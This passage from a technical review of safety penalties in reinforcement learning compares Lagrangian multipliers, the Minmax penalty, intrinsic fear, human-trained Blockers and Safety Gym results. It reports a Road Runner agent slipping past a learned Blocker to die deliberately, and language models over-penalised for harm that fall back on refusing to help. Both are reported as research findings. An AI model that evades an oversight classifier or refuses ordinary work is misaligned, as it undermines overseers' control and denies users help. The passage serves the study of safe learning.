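| Exactly 10 | Any value from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0 to 0.1 |
| Above 10 | 0 | 0 |

At the critical penalty of 10, the gain from leaving and the penalty for it cancel out, so every mixture of the two actions scores 0, including the permitted one, the overcautious one and the one that always fails. The critical penalty also does not depend on the limit. If the designer raised the limit to 0.05, the best permitted θ would be 0.5, but the critical penalty would still be 10.

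The example counts only the first decision. If an agent that stays has to choose again at every step, the best permitted θ falls from 1/10 to 1/11, but the critical penalty and the tie stay the same.

A standard result called strong duality seems to promise something better. It says that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian form have the same optimal value, and it holds here. With the constant term for the limit included, the Lagrangian is

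0.1θ(1 − 0.1p) + 0.001p.

The largest value over θ depends on p, and is smallest at p = 10, where it equals 0.01. The best permitted policy also earns 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the two problems have the same value.

However, strong duality guarantees only that the values match and that at least one policy solves both problems. Other solutions of the penalised problem may break the limit, and an algorithm that maximises the penalised return may find one of these, since all solutions have the same penalised return. Massiani and colleagues point out that algorithms that learn a policy and a multiplier together typically rely on the assumption that their solutions obey the limit.

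The difficulty arises because the best policy under a risk limit is often random, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. A random policy is optimal in an ordinary MDP only when the actions it chooses between are equally good. The right penalty therefore has to make those actions equally good, but then it doesn't determine how often the policy should take each one.

A penalty can also rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose a robot has three routes. The first has a return of 0 and no risk of failure, the second has a return of 0.5 and a 1% risk, and the third has a return of 2 and a 2% risk. If the risk must not exceed 1%, the second route is the best single choice. But no penalty selects it, because it beats the first route only if the penalty is below 50 and the third only if the penalty is above 150. Tossing a coin between the first and third routes is better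 than taking the second, since it gives an average return of 1 at the same 1% risk. A penalty of 100 makes this coin toss optimal, but it makes always taking the third route equally good.

None of this happens when the limit is zero and the agent can avoid failure, which is the case the threshold theorem covers. A limit of zero applies to every trajectory, not only to the average, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP restricted to the viability kernel, and the agent need not randomise. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks where the designer allows some risk.

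### A penalty for the lowest possible risk

Another approach is to aim for the lowest achievable risk instead of a set level. In *ROSARL* (short for "reward-only safe reinforcement learning"), Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for a penalty that makes every optimal policy as safe as possible, whatever the task rewards are. They call it the Minmax penalty.

Their setting has no discounting, and every episode ends in a terminal state, which is either a safe goal or an unsafe state. A policy is safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting point. They consider only policies that are certain to reach a terminal state eventually. This excludes policies such as keeping a car parked forever, which would otherwise often be the safest.

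The formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to a terminal state, over all starting states and policies. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For any two different policies, Nangue Tasse and colleagues find the state where their probabilities of a safe ending differ most. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. If every task reward lies between R_min and R_max, the Minmax penalty, written as a positive number, is

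p = (R_max − R_min)·D/C,

or −R_min if that is larger. It replaces whatever reward the agent would have received on entering the unsafe state.

The formula is based on the worst case. A riskier policy can earn at most about (R_max − R_min)·D more task reward than a safer one, because no policy lasts more than D steps on average. If its probability of failure is higher by at least C, its expected penalty is higher by at least Cp. Once Cp exceeds the largest possible gain in task reward, the riskier policy has a lower expected return.

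Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with a "chain-walk" of four states. From the start, one action leads to an intermediate state and from there to the goal, while the other leads directly to an unsafe state. Each move gives a reward of −1, so the safe route's two moves total −2. If entering the unsafe state gives only −1, the agent enters it. The agent takes the safe route once the penalty for entering the unsafe state exceeds 2. The formula gives the same threshold, because the rewards range from −1 to 0, D is 2 and C is 1.

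They then add randomness. With probability ε, each action at the start has the other action's outcome, and the agent has to spend another step in the intermediate state. For ε below 0.5, C is 1 − 2ε and D is still 2, so the formula gives a penalty of 2/(1 − 2ε), which rises to 2.5 at ε = 0.1 and to 4 at ε = 0.25. At ε = 0.5, the two actions are equally risky and C is zero, so the formula gives no finite penalty.

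### What survives of the theorem

The theorem in *ROSARL* makes two claims about environments in which C is above zero, and both need correction. The first is that any penalty larger than the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy safe for all task rewards in the range. The second is that any smaller penalty makes it unsafe for all of them.

As written, C is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe. This happens even in the chain-walk, where both actions in the intermediate state have the same effect, so policies that differ only there are equally likely to fail. Nangue Tasse and colleagues treat such differences as irrelevant, which is harmless in this case. But in a maze with two safe corridors to the goal, one long and one short, the choice of corridor affects the reward and C is still zero, so the theorem does not apply. Their claim that C is 1 in every deterministic task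 is also false.

A narrower definition fixes this by comparing the safest policy only with each less safe policy, rather than comparing every pair. Each less safe policy has a state where its extra probability of failure is largest, and C is the smallest of these largest values across all such policies. With finitely many states and actions, C is above zero whenever the choice of policy affects safety. The argument for large penalties then works, because an optimal policy must be at least as good as the safest policy from every state, and a less safe policy is worse from at least one.

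The range of rewards must also include zero. If every move has a reward of −1 and the designer sets both R_min and R_max to −1, the formula gives a penalty of 1 for the chain-walk, which is too small. Setting R_max to 0 gives the correct penalty of 2.

The claim about smaller penalties fails in a problem with a single step. Suppose the agent chooses between the goal, which gives a reward of 0, and an unsafe state, which gives −0.5, and that the stated bounds on rewards are −1 and 0. Both C and D are 1, so the Minmax penalty is 1. By the theorem, the optimal policy is unsafe, because 0.5 is less than 1. But the optimal policy goes to the goal, because 0 is greater than −0.5. If the goal gave −1, the optimal policy would choose the unsafe state, so a penalty of 0.5 is too small for some rewards in the range but not for all.

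The chain-walk has the same problem once it is random. At ε = 0.1, with a reward of −1 per move, a direct calculation gives a threshold of about 2.1, so a penalty of 2.3 makes the optimal policy safe, although the formula gives 2.5. As ε approaches 0.5, the formula's value grows without limit, while the threshold for this reward approaches only 3. Other rewards in the same range do need ever larger penalties, such as one that gives −1 for reaching the intermediate state by the safer action and 0 for reaching it by the riskier one.

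With these corrections, the formula gives a sufficient penalty for every task whose rewards stay within the range, though not the smallest one. A later version, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), no longer presents the formula as the exact threshold and instead gives lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty. It also states that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

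### Learning the penalty from the agent's own values

Calculating C and D requires the outcomes of every policy from every state, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues use a much simpler estimate in practice. The agent keeps a record of the lowest and highest rewards it has received and the lowest and highest state values it has estimated, all starting at zero. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with a penalty of

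V_max − V_min,

or −R_min if that is larger. The idea is that D steps at the highest reward are worth about V_max, and D steps at the lowest are worth about V_min. The method works with any algorithm that estimates state values, and the designer only has to say which states are unsafe.

The estimate leaves out C, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. In a random environment, C can be much smaller, so the estimate may be too low and the theorem's guarantee does not apply. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that the penalty corrects itself over time, because each accidental failure lowers the estimated values nearby, which widens the gap between V_max and V_min and raises the next penalty.

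The same feedback can also raise the penalty too far. The agent records only extremes, so its penalty can never fall. In a doomed state, the value is roughly minus the penalty, so each increase in the penalty lowers V_min and leads to another increase. Discounting weakens this loop, but without it nothing in the algorithm guarantees that the penalty stops rising.

The first experiment uses Lava Gridworld, a small grid where the agent must get around a wall to reach a goal without stepping on a square of lava. The agent earns 1 at the goal and loses 0.1 at each step. In the main version, a random action replaces the chosen one with probability 0.25. The agent learns by Q-learning, and the results are averages over 70 runs. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced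 safety and learning speed well.

The agent learned larger penalties as the probability of a random action rose from 0 to 0.25 and 0.5, with penalties ranging from roughly 1.25 to 2.75. It still fell into the lava more often, because it starts next to the lava and a random step can push it in under any policy.

The second experiment uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A simple robot crosses a plane to a goal among obstacles, which it detects with a simulated distance sensor. Nangue Tasse and colleagues made the standard task harder by ending the episode with a reward of −1 at any collision. They compared four methods over 10 runs each, with episodes of at most 1,000 steps:

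- Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a common learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.
- TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier on collisions.
- Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds a cost limit into each update.
- TRPO with the learned Minmax penalty.

The two constrained methods used a cost limit of zero, which gave the best results of the limits tried. TRPO and both constrained methods learned to collect reward quickly along risky paths and kept a fairly high failure rate. The learned penalty reduced failures sharply but gave lower returns, partly because the task also rewards moving towards the goal, and a detour around obstacles collects that reward more slowly. In a simpler task with one large obstacle, random actions with a probability of up to 0.5 had little effect on failures or returns over five runs.

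These results support using a larger penalty, but they are weaker evidence for learning the penalty. Ordinary TRPO received a fixed −1 for each collision, and the comparison did not include TRPO with a larger fixed penalty, such as 5 or 10, which might have done as well.

Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) present the method again with less theory in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*. The penalty is now just the difference between the highest and lowest estimated state values, and the abstract doesn't mention controllability or diameter. They emphasise that the method adds no settings to tune and report that it learns safe policies in complex continuous control tasks.

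### Unsafe states that do not end the episode, and degrees of harm

Nangue Tasse and colleagues state two main limits of their 2023 theory, one of which is that it covers only unsafe states that end the episode. When they used the original Safety Gym task, where the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on, the learned penalty still led to fewer violations than the other methods, but the robot struggled to collect reward. The robot receives the penalty at every step it spends in a hazard, so a single mistake can bring a total penalty many times larger than intended.

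The theory also treats all failures as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should be penalized less for breaking a vase than for hitting a baby, and suggest multiplying the Minmax penalty by a weight for each kind of harm. A weight below 1 would let the agent pass closer to the danger, but it would remove the guarantee of lowest risk. The designer would again have to decide how much reward justifies a given chance of harm.

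Designers can also put safety first without choosing a penalty. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*, first minimise the probability of failure and then maximise return among the safest policies. Their algorithm learns which actions to exclude in each state, and a version for larger problems gives unsafe state-action pairs such low Q-values that the agent avoids them. They report near-maximal safety and a good balance between safety and reward in driving and control tasks. But because safety always comes first, the agent will give up any amount of reward for a tiny reduction in risk.

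## What penalties do to the learning process

A penalty that is large enough in theory can still fail in training. It can distort a neural network's value estimates or discourage the agent from exploring, and it can lose its effect once the agent stops incurring it.

### Rare and very large targets

Q-learning trains a network by adjusting its weights to shrink the squared difference between its estimate and a target value. Each adjustment is proportional to the difference. If most targets are within about 1 of the estimate and a crash produces a target of −1,000, that one experience changes the weights about a thousand times as much as an ordinary one. The estimates for safe states change too, because they depend on the same weights, whereas in a table of Q-values only the entry for the crash would change.

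Large penalties also make estimates noisy when failure happens by chance. Suppose an action causes a crash 1% of the time and the penalty is 1,000. The expected penalty is 10, but an agent that tries the action 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no crash, and the action then looks harmless. Estimating the expected penalty to within about 1 takes roughly 10,000 tries. If two safe routes differ by less than 1 in task reward, noise from the penalty can hide which one is better.

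Programmers often protect the network by clipping rewards to a narrow range, but clipping also shrinks the penalty. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Trial without Error* when they used Space Invaders, where their algorithm turned every reward into +1 or −1. With their discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 100, so a penalty of 1 cannot outweigh what the agent might gain by misbehaving. They add that deep reinforcement learning algorithms do not always handle extremely large or small rewards easily.

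### Agents that stop exploring

Knox and colleagues discuss a beginner who learns not to drive, and the same problem can arise in other tasks. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for crossing a workshop and a penalty of 1,000 for a collision. At first it collides in 20% of its attempts, so its average reward per attempt is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −192. Standing still earns 0, so the robot learns to stand still, which is the better choice at its current level of skill. With practice it would collide only once in 1,000 attempts and average about 9 per attempt, but it never gets that practice because it stands still.

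If the robot underestimates a danger, it will eventually fail and correct the estimate, but it can't easily correct an overestimate, because it avoids the action and collects no evidence that the estimate is wrong. Ray, Achiam and Amodei warn in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent will learn unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. The fixed penalties in the *ROSARL* grid experiments had both effects in milder form.

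Knox and colleagues' remedy, a low penalty that rises with skill, would get the robot moving. With a penalty of 20, the beginner's crossing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, tested a version of this in which the cost limit starts at twice its final value and tightens over the first 50 rounds of training. With the final limit applied from the start, the agent earned much less in the early part of an easy navigation task. In a harder task with more obstacles, its rewards were much lower and varied more between runs. Zhang and Guo conclude that an agent can fail to learn an effective policy without the lenient period. However, the lenient period raises the failure rate early in training, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real robot.

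### Forgetting what failure is like

An agent that has learned to avoid failure stops producing examples of it. On the ledge in Task A, with γ = 0.9, k = 3 and a penalty of 100, the true value of leaving is about −70 and the value of staying is 0. Suppose the agent trains on a replay buffer, a store of its latest 10,000 experiences. After 10,000 steps on safe ground, the last fall drops out of the buffer. The network keeps updating its weights to fit the experiences of staying, and its estimate for leaving can drift because the buffer has no falls left to correct it. If the estimate drifts above 0, the agent walks off the ledge again. A larger penalty doesn't prevent this drift, though the estimate has to drift further before the agent leaves.

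Keeping every experience has limited benefit when falls are rare, because random batches seldom include them. If an agent has fallen ten times in a million steps, only about one in 3,000 random batches of 32 experiences contains a fall.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates the effect with a small game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 at each step, with some random noise. The reward equals the player's position, so it increases up the slope, but a player who passes either end falls off and the episode ends. The best policy is to go right below a certain point and left above it. A deep Q-network (DQN), the standard combination of Q-learning and a neural network, found a good policy quickly. With further training, its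 policy degraded to moving right from every position, and it kept falling off periodically. On a pole-balancing task, the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, is a second network F(s) that estimates the probability that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. The designer only has to recognise a catastrophe after it happens. Training then works as follows:

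1. When a catastrophe occurs, the agent puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer. The number of states is called the fear radius. Earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer.
2. After each step, the agent trains the fear network on a sample that is half danger states, labelled 1, and half safe states, labelled 0.
3. The agent subtracts the estimated danger of the next state from the Q-learning target:

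y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 40 and a 50% estimated chance of catastrophe, the target falls by 20. If the next state is a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. The danger buffer keeps everything stored in it, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. Danger states therefore make up half of each sample, however long ago the agent last failed.

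For Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, phased in over 1,000 steps. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In pole balancing, a radius of 5 gave mixed results. Some agents survived for millions of steps, while others failed often. In those that failed often, the fear network signaled danger only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20. They suspect that the successful agents benefited from intermediate danger estimates, between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguish mildly dangerous states from hopeless ones.

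Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear brought higher scores and fewer deaths. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary DQN scored nothing in the few thousand episodes allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Seaquest, scores rose but the death rate stayed about the same. They suggest that the agent may have found a way of playing in which the extra points made up for the deaths. The penalty from a fear factor of 0.5 is finite, so this can happen even if the agent forgets nothing.

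A theorem limits how much the extra penalty can reduce average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, then a policy that is optimal with a perfect fear network loses at most λε in average reward per step. For λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. With the same λ and ε = 0.05, the bound is 2, which exceeds the full range of rewards and so guarantees nothing. The same may be true for tasks that have to be done close to a hazard.

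The experiments show that a standard DQN forgets, but they are weaker evidence about penalties. The DQN in Adventure Seeker and pole balancing lost only its future rewards when it failed, and Lipton and colleagues do not report results for a DQN with a fixed penalty of similar size. They did try sampling catastrophes more often from memory without the fear penalty, but this did not help.

### Testing a penalty larger than any possible gain

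Saunders and colleagues tested penalties more directly. They defined a catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. In all three, the player can still avoid the catastrophe at the last moment, so the difficulty is not that agents reach states where catastrophe is inevitable. Without intervention, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

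In Saunders and colleagues' main method, a human watched the agent for about 4.5 hours, blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect, and penalized the agent for trying. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions and take over. For comparison, other agents had the same human protection at first, but afterwards received only the penalty, with nothing to block them. In Pong and Road Runner, this penalty exceeded the highest return an agent could earn in an episode by 46 points and 15,000 points respectively, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile.

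The penalised agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained Pong agent, still protected by the Blocker, attempted a catastrophic action. They varied whether the agent kept learning and whether it sampled actions from its policy or always took the most probable one.

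| Choice of action | Learning | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---:|
| Random | On | 0.012 |
| Most probable | On | 0.079 |
| Random | Off | 0.003 |
| Most probable | Off | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while learning continued. Switching off learning reduced the attempts by three quarters, and switching off both learning and randomness eliminated them. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. The Pong agent had no replay buffer and updated its network from its latest 20 steps, so the penalty stopped influencing it soon after it stopped attempting catastrophic actions. These results suggest that the agent was forgetting, and that the size of the penalty was not the problem. They also suggest stopping training once the policy is safe, though this isn't an option for an agent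 that has to keep adapting.

Agents under the Blocker had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and earned more reward than the penalised agents. The Pong Blocker was also reliable with agents of different designs, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It classified state-action pairs by whether a human would block them, so its criterion did not depend on the agent's rewards.

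In Road Runner, which was harder, agents can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to die by waiting for its pursuer in the top corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for agents without oversight.

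When failures are rare, the human also has to label more observations to find them. In Pong, labelling took 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid the zone and tried to enter it only once in 100,000 observations, collecting the same number would have taken about 110 days. Later methods still use interventions as a source of penalties. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one called RLIF, which gives a robot a negative reward at the moment a human takes over, so the robot can learn even if the human's correction is far from ideal.

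### Adjusting the penalty during training

OpenAI's post *Safety Gym* (2019) compares a Lagrange multiplier to a fine for collisions. The designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the fine rises until the driver meets that rate.

If C is the cost measured in the latest batch of episodes, d is the limit and η is a small step size, the usual update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

For example, let the limit be 25 violations per episode and η = 0.02, and let λ start at 0. If the agent's cost falls from 60 to 50 to 35 over three updates, the multiplier changes as follows:

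| Update | Cost C | C − d | New λ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 35 | 10 | 1.4 |

By the third update the agent is close to the limit, but λ adds up all the past violations, so it keeps rising until the cost falls to 25. Suppose a multiplier of 1 would have been enough to hold the cost there. At 1.4 the agent is too cautious, and its cost might fall to 10. Each update then lowers λ by 0.3, so after two updates it is 0.8, which is too low, and the cost climbs past the limit again. A smaller η makes the swings gentler, but the agent then spends longer above the limit at the start of training.

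Control engineers face this problem with thermostats and cruise control, and their standard solution is to respond to the current error and its rate of change as well as the accumulated total. Achiam applies this idea to multipliers in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the weight on cost in the example is λ plus 0.02 times the current excess, the three updates give weights of 1.4, 1.7 and 1.6. The weight is higher early on, when the violations are worst, and starts to fall before the agent reaches the limit.

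Better control can't remove every oscillation. In Massiani and colleagues' two-action example, the limit on discounted risk is 0.01, but the agent's risk drops from 0.1 to 0 as the penalty rises past 10. Each update with the risky policy raises the penalty in proportion to 0.09, and each update with the safe one lowers it in proportion to 0.01. The penalty therefore hovers around 10, and the agent follows the risky policy in about one update out of ten. Its average risk over training is 0.01, which meets the limit, but training can still end on the risky policy, which has ten times the allowed risk.

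### The Safety Gym comparison

Ray and colleagues built the Safety Gym benchmark to compare such methods. It has three simulated robots (a simple point robot, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged walker) and three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box). Each pairing of robot and task has two levels of difficulty, making 18 environments. The positions of goals and hazards change in every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe path. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the final policy's reward and cost, as well as the average cost over all of training, because an agent may end up safe after many collisions.

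Ray and colleagues tested CPO, which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, and two standard algorithms, TRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), each with and without a Lagrange multiplier. The versions of TRPO and PPO without a multiplier ignored the cost and often behaved unsafely. The Lagrangian versions did better than CPO, which surprised the researchers because it reversed an earlier result. A plausible reason is that a multiplier keeps rising for as long as the violations continue, whereas CPO relies on a fresh estimate from limited data each time and keeps no record of earlier penalties that were too small.

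None of the baselines had a fixed penalty above zero, so the benchmark doesn't show that an adjusted penalty is better than a well-chosen fixed one. Ray and colleagues instead argue that a designer can't work out beforehand which fixed penalty will produce a given level of safety, and that even a penalty that makes the optimal policy safe doesn't limit failures while the agent is learning. They also conjecture that keeping cost separate from reward makes safety easier to transfer. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a factory robot is building, but a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. The 2019 experiments did not test this conjecture, and OpenAI listed safe transfer among the open problems.

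Later results on the same benchmark agree with the ranking. Zhang and Guo ran PPO, PPO with a multiplier and CPO in six Safety Gym environments with a limit of 25 violations per episode. PPO with the multiplier stayed close to the limit, while plain PPO and CPO went well over it in all six environments. Each average comes from only three runs, and the code for the three methods was already available, so this is a modest replication.

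### Penalties that grow with estimated danger

A multiplier applies one weight to costs everywhere. Another approach reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how dangerous a safety critic estimates its behavior to be. Intrinsic fear was an early example, and two recent methods scale the reward instead of subtracting from it.

Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, replace the reward r with

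- (1 − λD)r if r is positive or zero,
- λDr if r is negative,

where D is the critic's estimate of the discounted probability of failure and λ is a weight. Actual failures bring a fixed penalty, calculated with the bound of Thomas and colleagues.

On the ledge, a perfect critic with a discount factor of 0.9 and λ = 1 would estimate the danger of the three steps as 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9. The rewards of 1 shrink to 0.27, 0.19 and 0.1, and their discounted sum falls from 2.71 to 0.52. If the fall still brings a single penalty p, the penalty threshold in Task A drops from 3.7 to about 0.72 because walking out now earns less reward.

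As a side effect, the treatment of negative rewards removes them wherever the critic predicts no danger, because D is zero there. In Task B, an agent that stays on safe ground would otherwise lose 1 per step for fuel, but with this change it loses nothing, as in Task A. This makes staying safe more attractive, but also removes any reason to save fuel.

Honari and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks, such as running without falling or exceeding a speed limit, flying a drone in a circle within a boundary, and turning an egg in a robotic hand without crushing it. They compared it with six alternatives, including Lagrangian methods and an agent that received only the fixed penalty. Their method had the highest returns and the fewest failures in two tasks. In three it was clearly safer with similar returns, and in the other two it had higher returns and was nearly always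 the safest. The comparison with the fixed-penalty agent is the most informative, because it isolates the effect of scaling the rewards. But they switched off pretraining for every method, which may have put those designed to use it at a disadvantage. They also had to choose how aggressive their agent should be for each task, and a more aggressive setting improved results for one walking robot but worsened them for another.

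Zhang and Guo multiply each reward by a weight that depends on x, the cost so far in the episode plus the critic's estimate of the cost still to come:

f(x) = [1 − bˣ⁻ᵈ] · bᵈ/(bᵈ − 1).

With their settings of b = 3 and d = 25, the weight stays close to 1 until the agent has almost used up its allowance:

| Expected total cost x | Weight on the reward |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.996 |
| 24 | 0.67 |
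| 25 | 0 |
| 26 | −2 |
| 28 | −26 |

An agent well within the limit therefore learns from nearly unchanged rewards, which avoids some of the overcaution that a uniform penalty causes. Past the limit, a reward of 1 quickly becomes a large penalty. But the method relies on rewards being positive. A reward of −1 at x = 28 becomes +26, so the agent would be rewarded for doing its task badly once it had broken the limit.

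In all six Safety Gym environments, this method and PPO with a multiplier both kept costs close to the limit, but this method earned higher rewards. CPO matched or exceeded this method's rewards in several environments, but only by going far over the limit. Zhang and Guo also let the policy learn directly from the critic's gradient, which indicates what changes would reduce future costs. Without this, rewards rose much more slowly, so the shape of the penalty accounts for only part of the improvement.

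### Language models

Developers who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning must also choose how heavily to penalize harm. A model that answers every question will sometimes give harmful answers, but one that is penalized too heavily can avoid harm by refusing to help, much as a robot can avoid collisions by standing still. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues asked people to judge the helpfulness and harmfulness of answers separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements, and used a Lagrange multiplier to set the weight on cost during fine-tuning.

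Fixed weights did worse than the adjusted multiplier. Very low or very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and moderate weights came closer. This is probably because the right weight changes during training. A model that often gives harmful answers needs a high weight to discourage them, but later in training the same weight mainly produces refusals.

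## How learned safety values depend on task returns

The right weight on safety can change when an agent gets a new task, as it can during training. An agent that stays safe in one task may have learned only that the dangerous actions were worth less than the alternatives, not which actions are dangerous. The task can influence what the agent learns through the size of the penalty, the penalised value function, the policy that a safety critic evaluates, and the data that the agent collects.

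### The same ledge needs different penalties

On the ledge with γ = 0.9 and k = 3, leaving is worth 2.71 − 0.729p in both tasks. Staying forever is worth 0 in Task A and −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10 in Task B, where the agent loses 1 at every step.

With a penalty of 5, leaving is worth about −0.9. That is less than 0, so the agent stays on safe ground in Task A. But it is far more than −10, so in Task B the agent walks off the ledge. To prevent this, the penalty has to satisfy

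2.71 − 0.729p < −10, which means p > 17.4.

The agent in Task B can perfectly estimate the length of the ledge and the penalty for falling and still leave the ledge, because a penalty of 5 reduces its return less than burning fuel forever would.

For any reward r on safe ground, the threshold is about 3.7 − 13.7r, so each extra unit of loss per step adds 13.7 to the penalty required. If staying gives a reward of 0.3 per step, the total return is 3, more than the 2.71 available on the ledge, and the agent needs no penalty. An agent trained on that task could have a perfect safety record and then walk off the ledge after adapting to Task A.

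A designer who can recognise the unsafe pair could apply a local penalty when the agent leaves, instead of waiting for the fall. The penalty would then not be discounted, but it would still have to exceed the difference in return, which is 2.71 in Task A and 12.71 in Task B.

A Lagrange multiplier depends on the task in the same way. Suppose an agent with a cost limit of zero has settled on safe ground in Task A with a multiplier of 4. When Task B begins, the agent starts leaving safe ground again, and the multiplier has to rise past 17.4 before it stops. If each batch of falls adds 0.1 to the multiplier, this takes about 134 batches. In the two-action example of Massiani and colleagues, the critical penalty is 10 because leaving earns a reward of 1. If leaving earned 2, the critical penalty would be 20, even though the dynamics, the failure state and the risk limit would be the same.

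One way around this is to choose a penalty large enough for the worst task the agent might face. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the bound of Thomas and colleagues gives a single penalty of 17.4, which is enough for both tasks and any other with rewards in that range. But the designer has to know the range in advance and accept the effects of a large penalty on learning, even in tasks that need only a small one.

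### Reading safety from a penalised value

Massiani and colleagues show that the values alone are enough to identify the unsafe actions if the penalty exceeds the threshold in their theorem. The upper limit on the value of an unsafe state-action pair is then below the lower limit on the value of a pair in the viable set, so any cut-off α between the two limits separates the groups exactly. The viability kernel consists of the states with at least one action whose Q-value reaches α. If the penalty is also large enough for every state in the kernel to have a higher value than every state outside it, a cut-off between those state values identifies the kernel too.

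With a penalty of 20, which is sufficient in both tasks, the ledge gives the following values:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value of staying | 0 | −10 |
| Value of leaving | −11.9 | −11.9 |
| Highest cut-off that allows staying | 0 | −10 |

A designer who looked only at Task A might choose a cut-off of −5, which allows staying and forbids leaving. In Task B, the same cut-off forbids both of the agent's actions.

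Raising the penalty does not help. A penalty of 100 lowers the value of leaving to about −70, but staying is still worth −10 in Task B. The upper end of the range is the lowest value of any safe action. Safe actions never incur the penalty, so this value depends entirely on task returns.

The designer could instead freeze the values from Task A and keep using them with the cut-off of −5. This would work in Task B because the viable set is the same in both tasks. The filter can fail, however, if the agent keeps learning while the cut-off stays fixed. Suppose each update replaces the old estimate for staying with −1 + 0.9 times that estimate. Starting from 0, the estimate falls below −5 after seven updates, and the filter then forbids the only safe action.

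A common cut-off exists if the designer knows the lowest possible reward. With rewards of at least −1, no safe action can be worth less than −10, so a cut-off of −11 works in both tasks when the penalty is 20. However, the values in Task B are only 1.9 apart, so an error of about 1 in the learned values could put an action on the wrong side of the cut-off. The designer can also subtract the lowest reward from every reward received before failure, so that none is negative. Safe actions are then worth at least 0 in every task, and 0 works as a cut-off once the penalty is large enough.

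The range of cut-offs that work can be narrow, as in the satellite simulation of Massiani and colleagues. When the reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty is enough, and a cut-off of 0 recovers the kernel. The same cut-off works when the satellite is rewarded for being near its target height, provided the penalty is sufficient. But when high speeds and thruster use are given negative rewards, the cut-off has to lie between −4.54 and −4.53. A cut-off of 0 then recovers only part of the kernel, and the satellite may be unable to remain inside that part.

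These ranges apply to penalties close to the minimum. A larger penalty would extend their lower ends, but a designer would still have to recalculate the upper end whenever the reward changed. Zero reward removes this need because the value then consists only of the discounted penalty for failure. If the penalty is 1, the value of an action is the negative of its discounted risk.

### A safety critic evaluates a policy

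A safety critic estimates this risk directly. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define one using an indicator I(s), which is 1 in a failure state and 0 in any other. Their critic satisfies the Bellman equation

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s))·γ_safe·E[Q_safe(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy takes there. In a failure state the score is 1. In any other state it is the expected score of the next state-action pair, multiplied by a safety discount γ_safe. A neural network can learn the scores in much the same way as ordinary Q-values.

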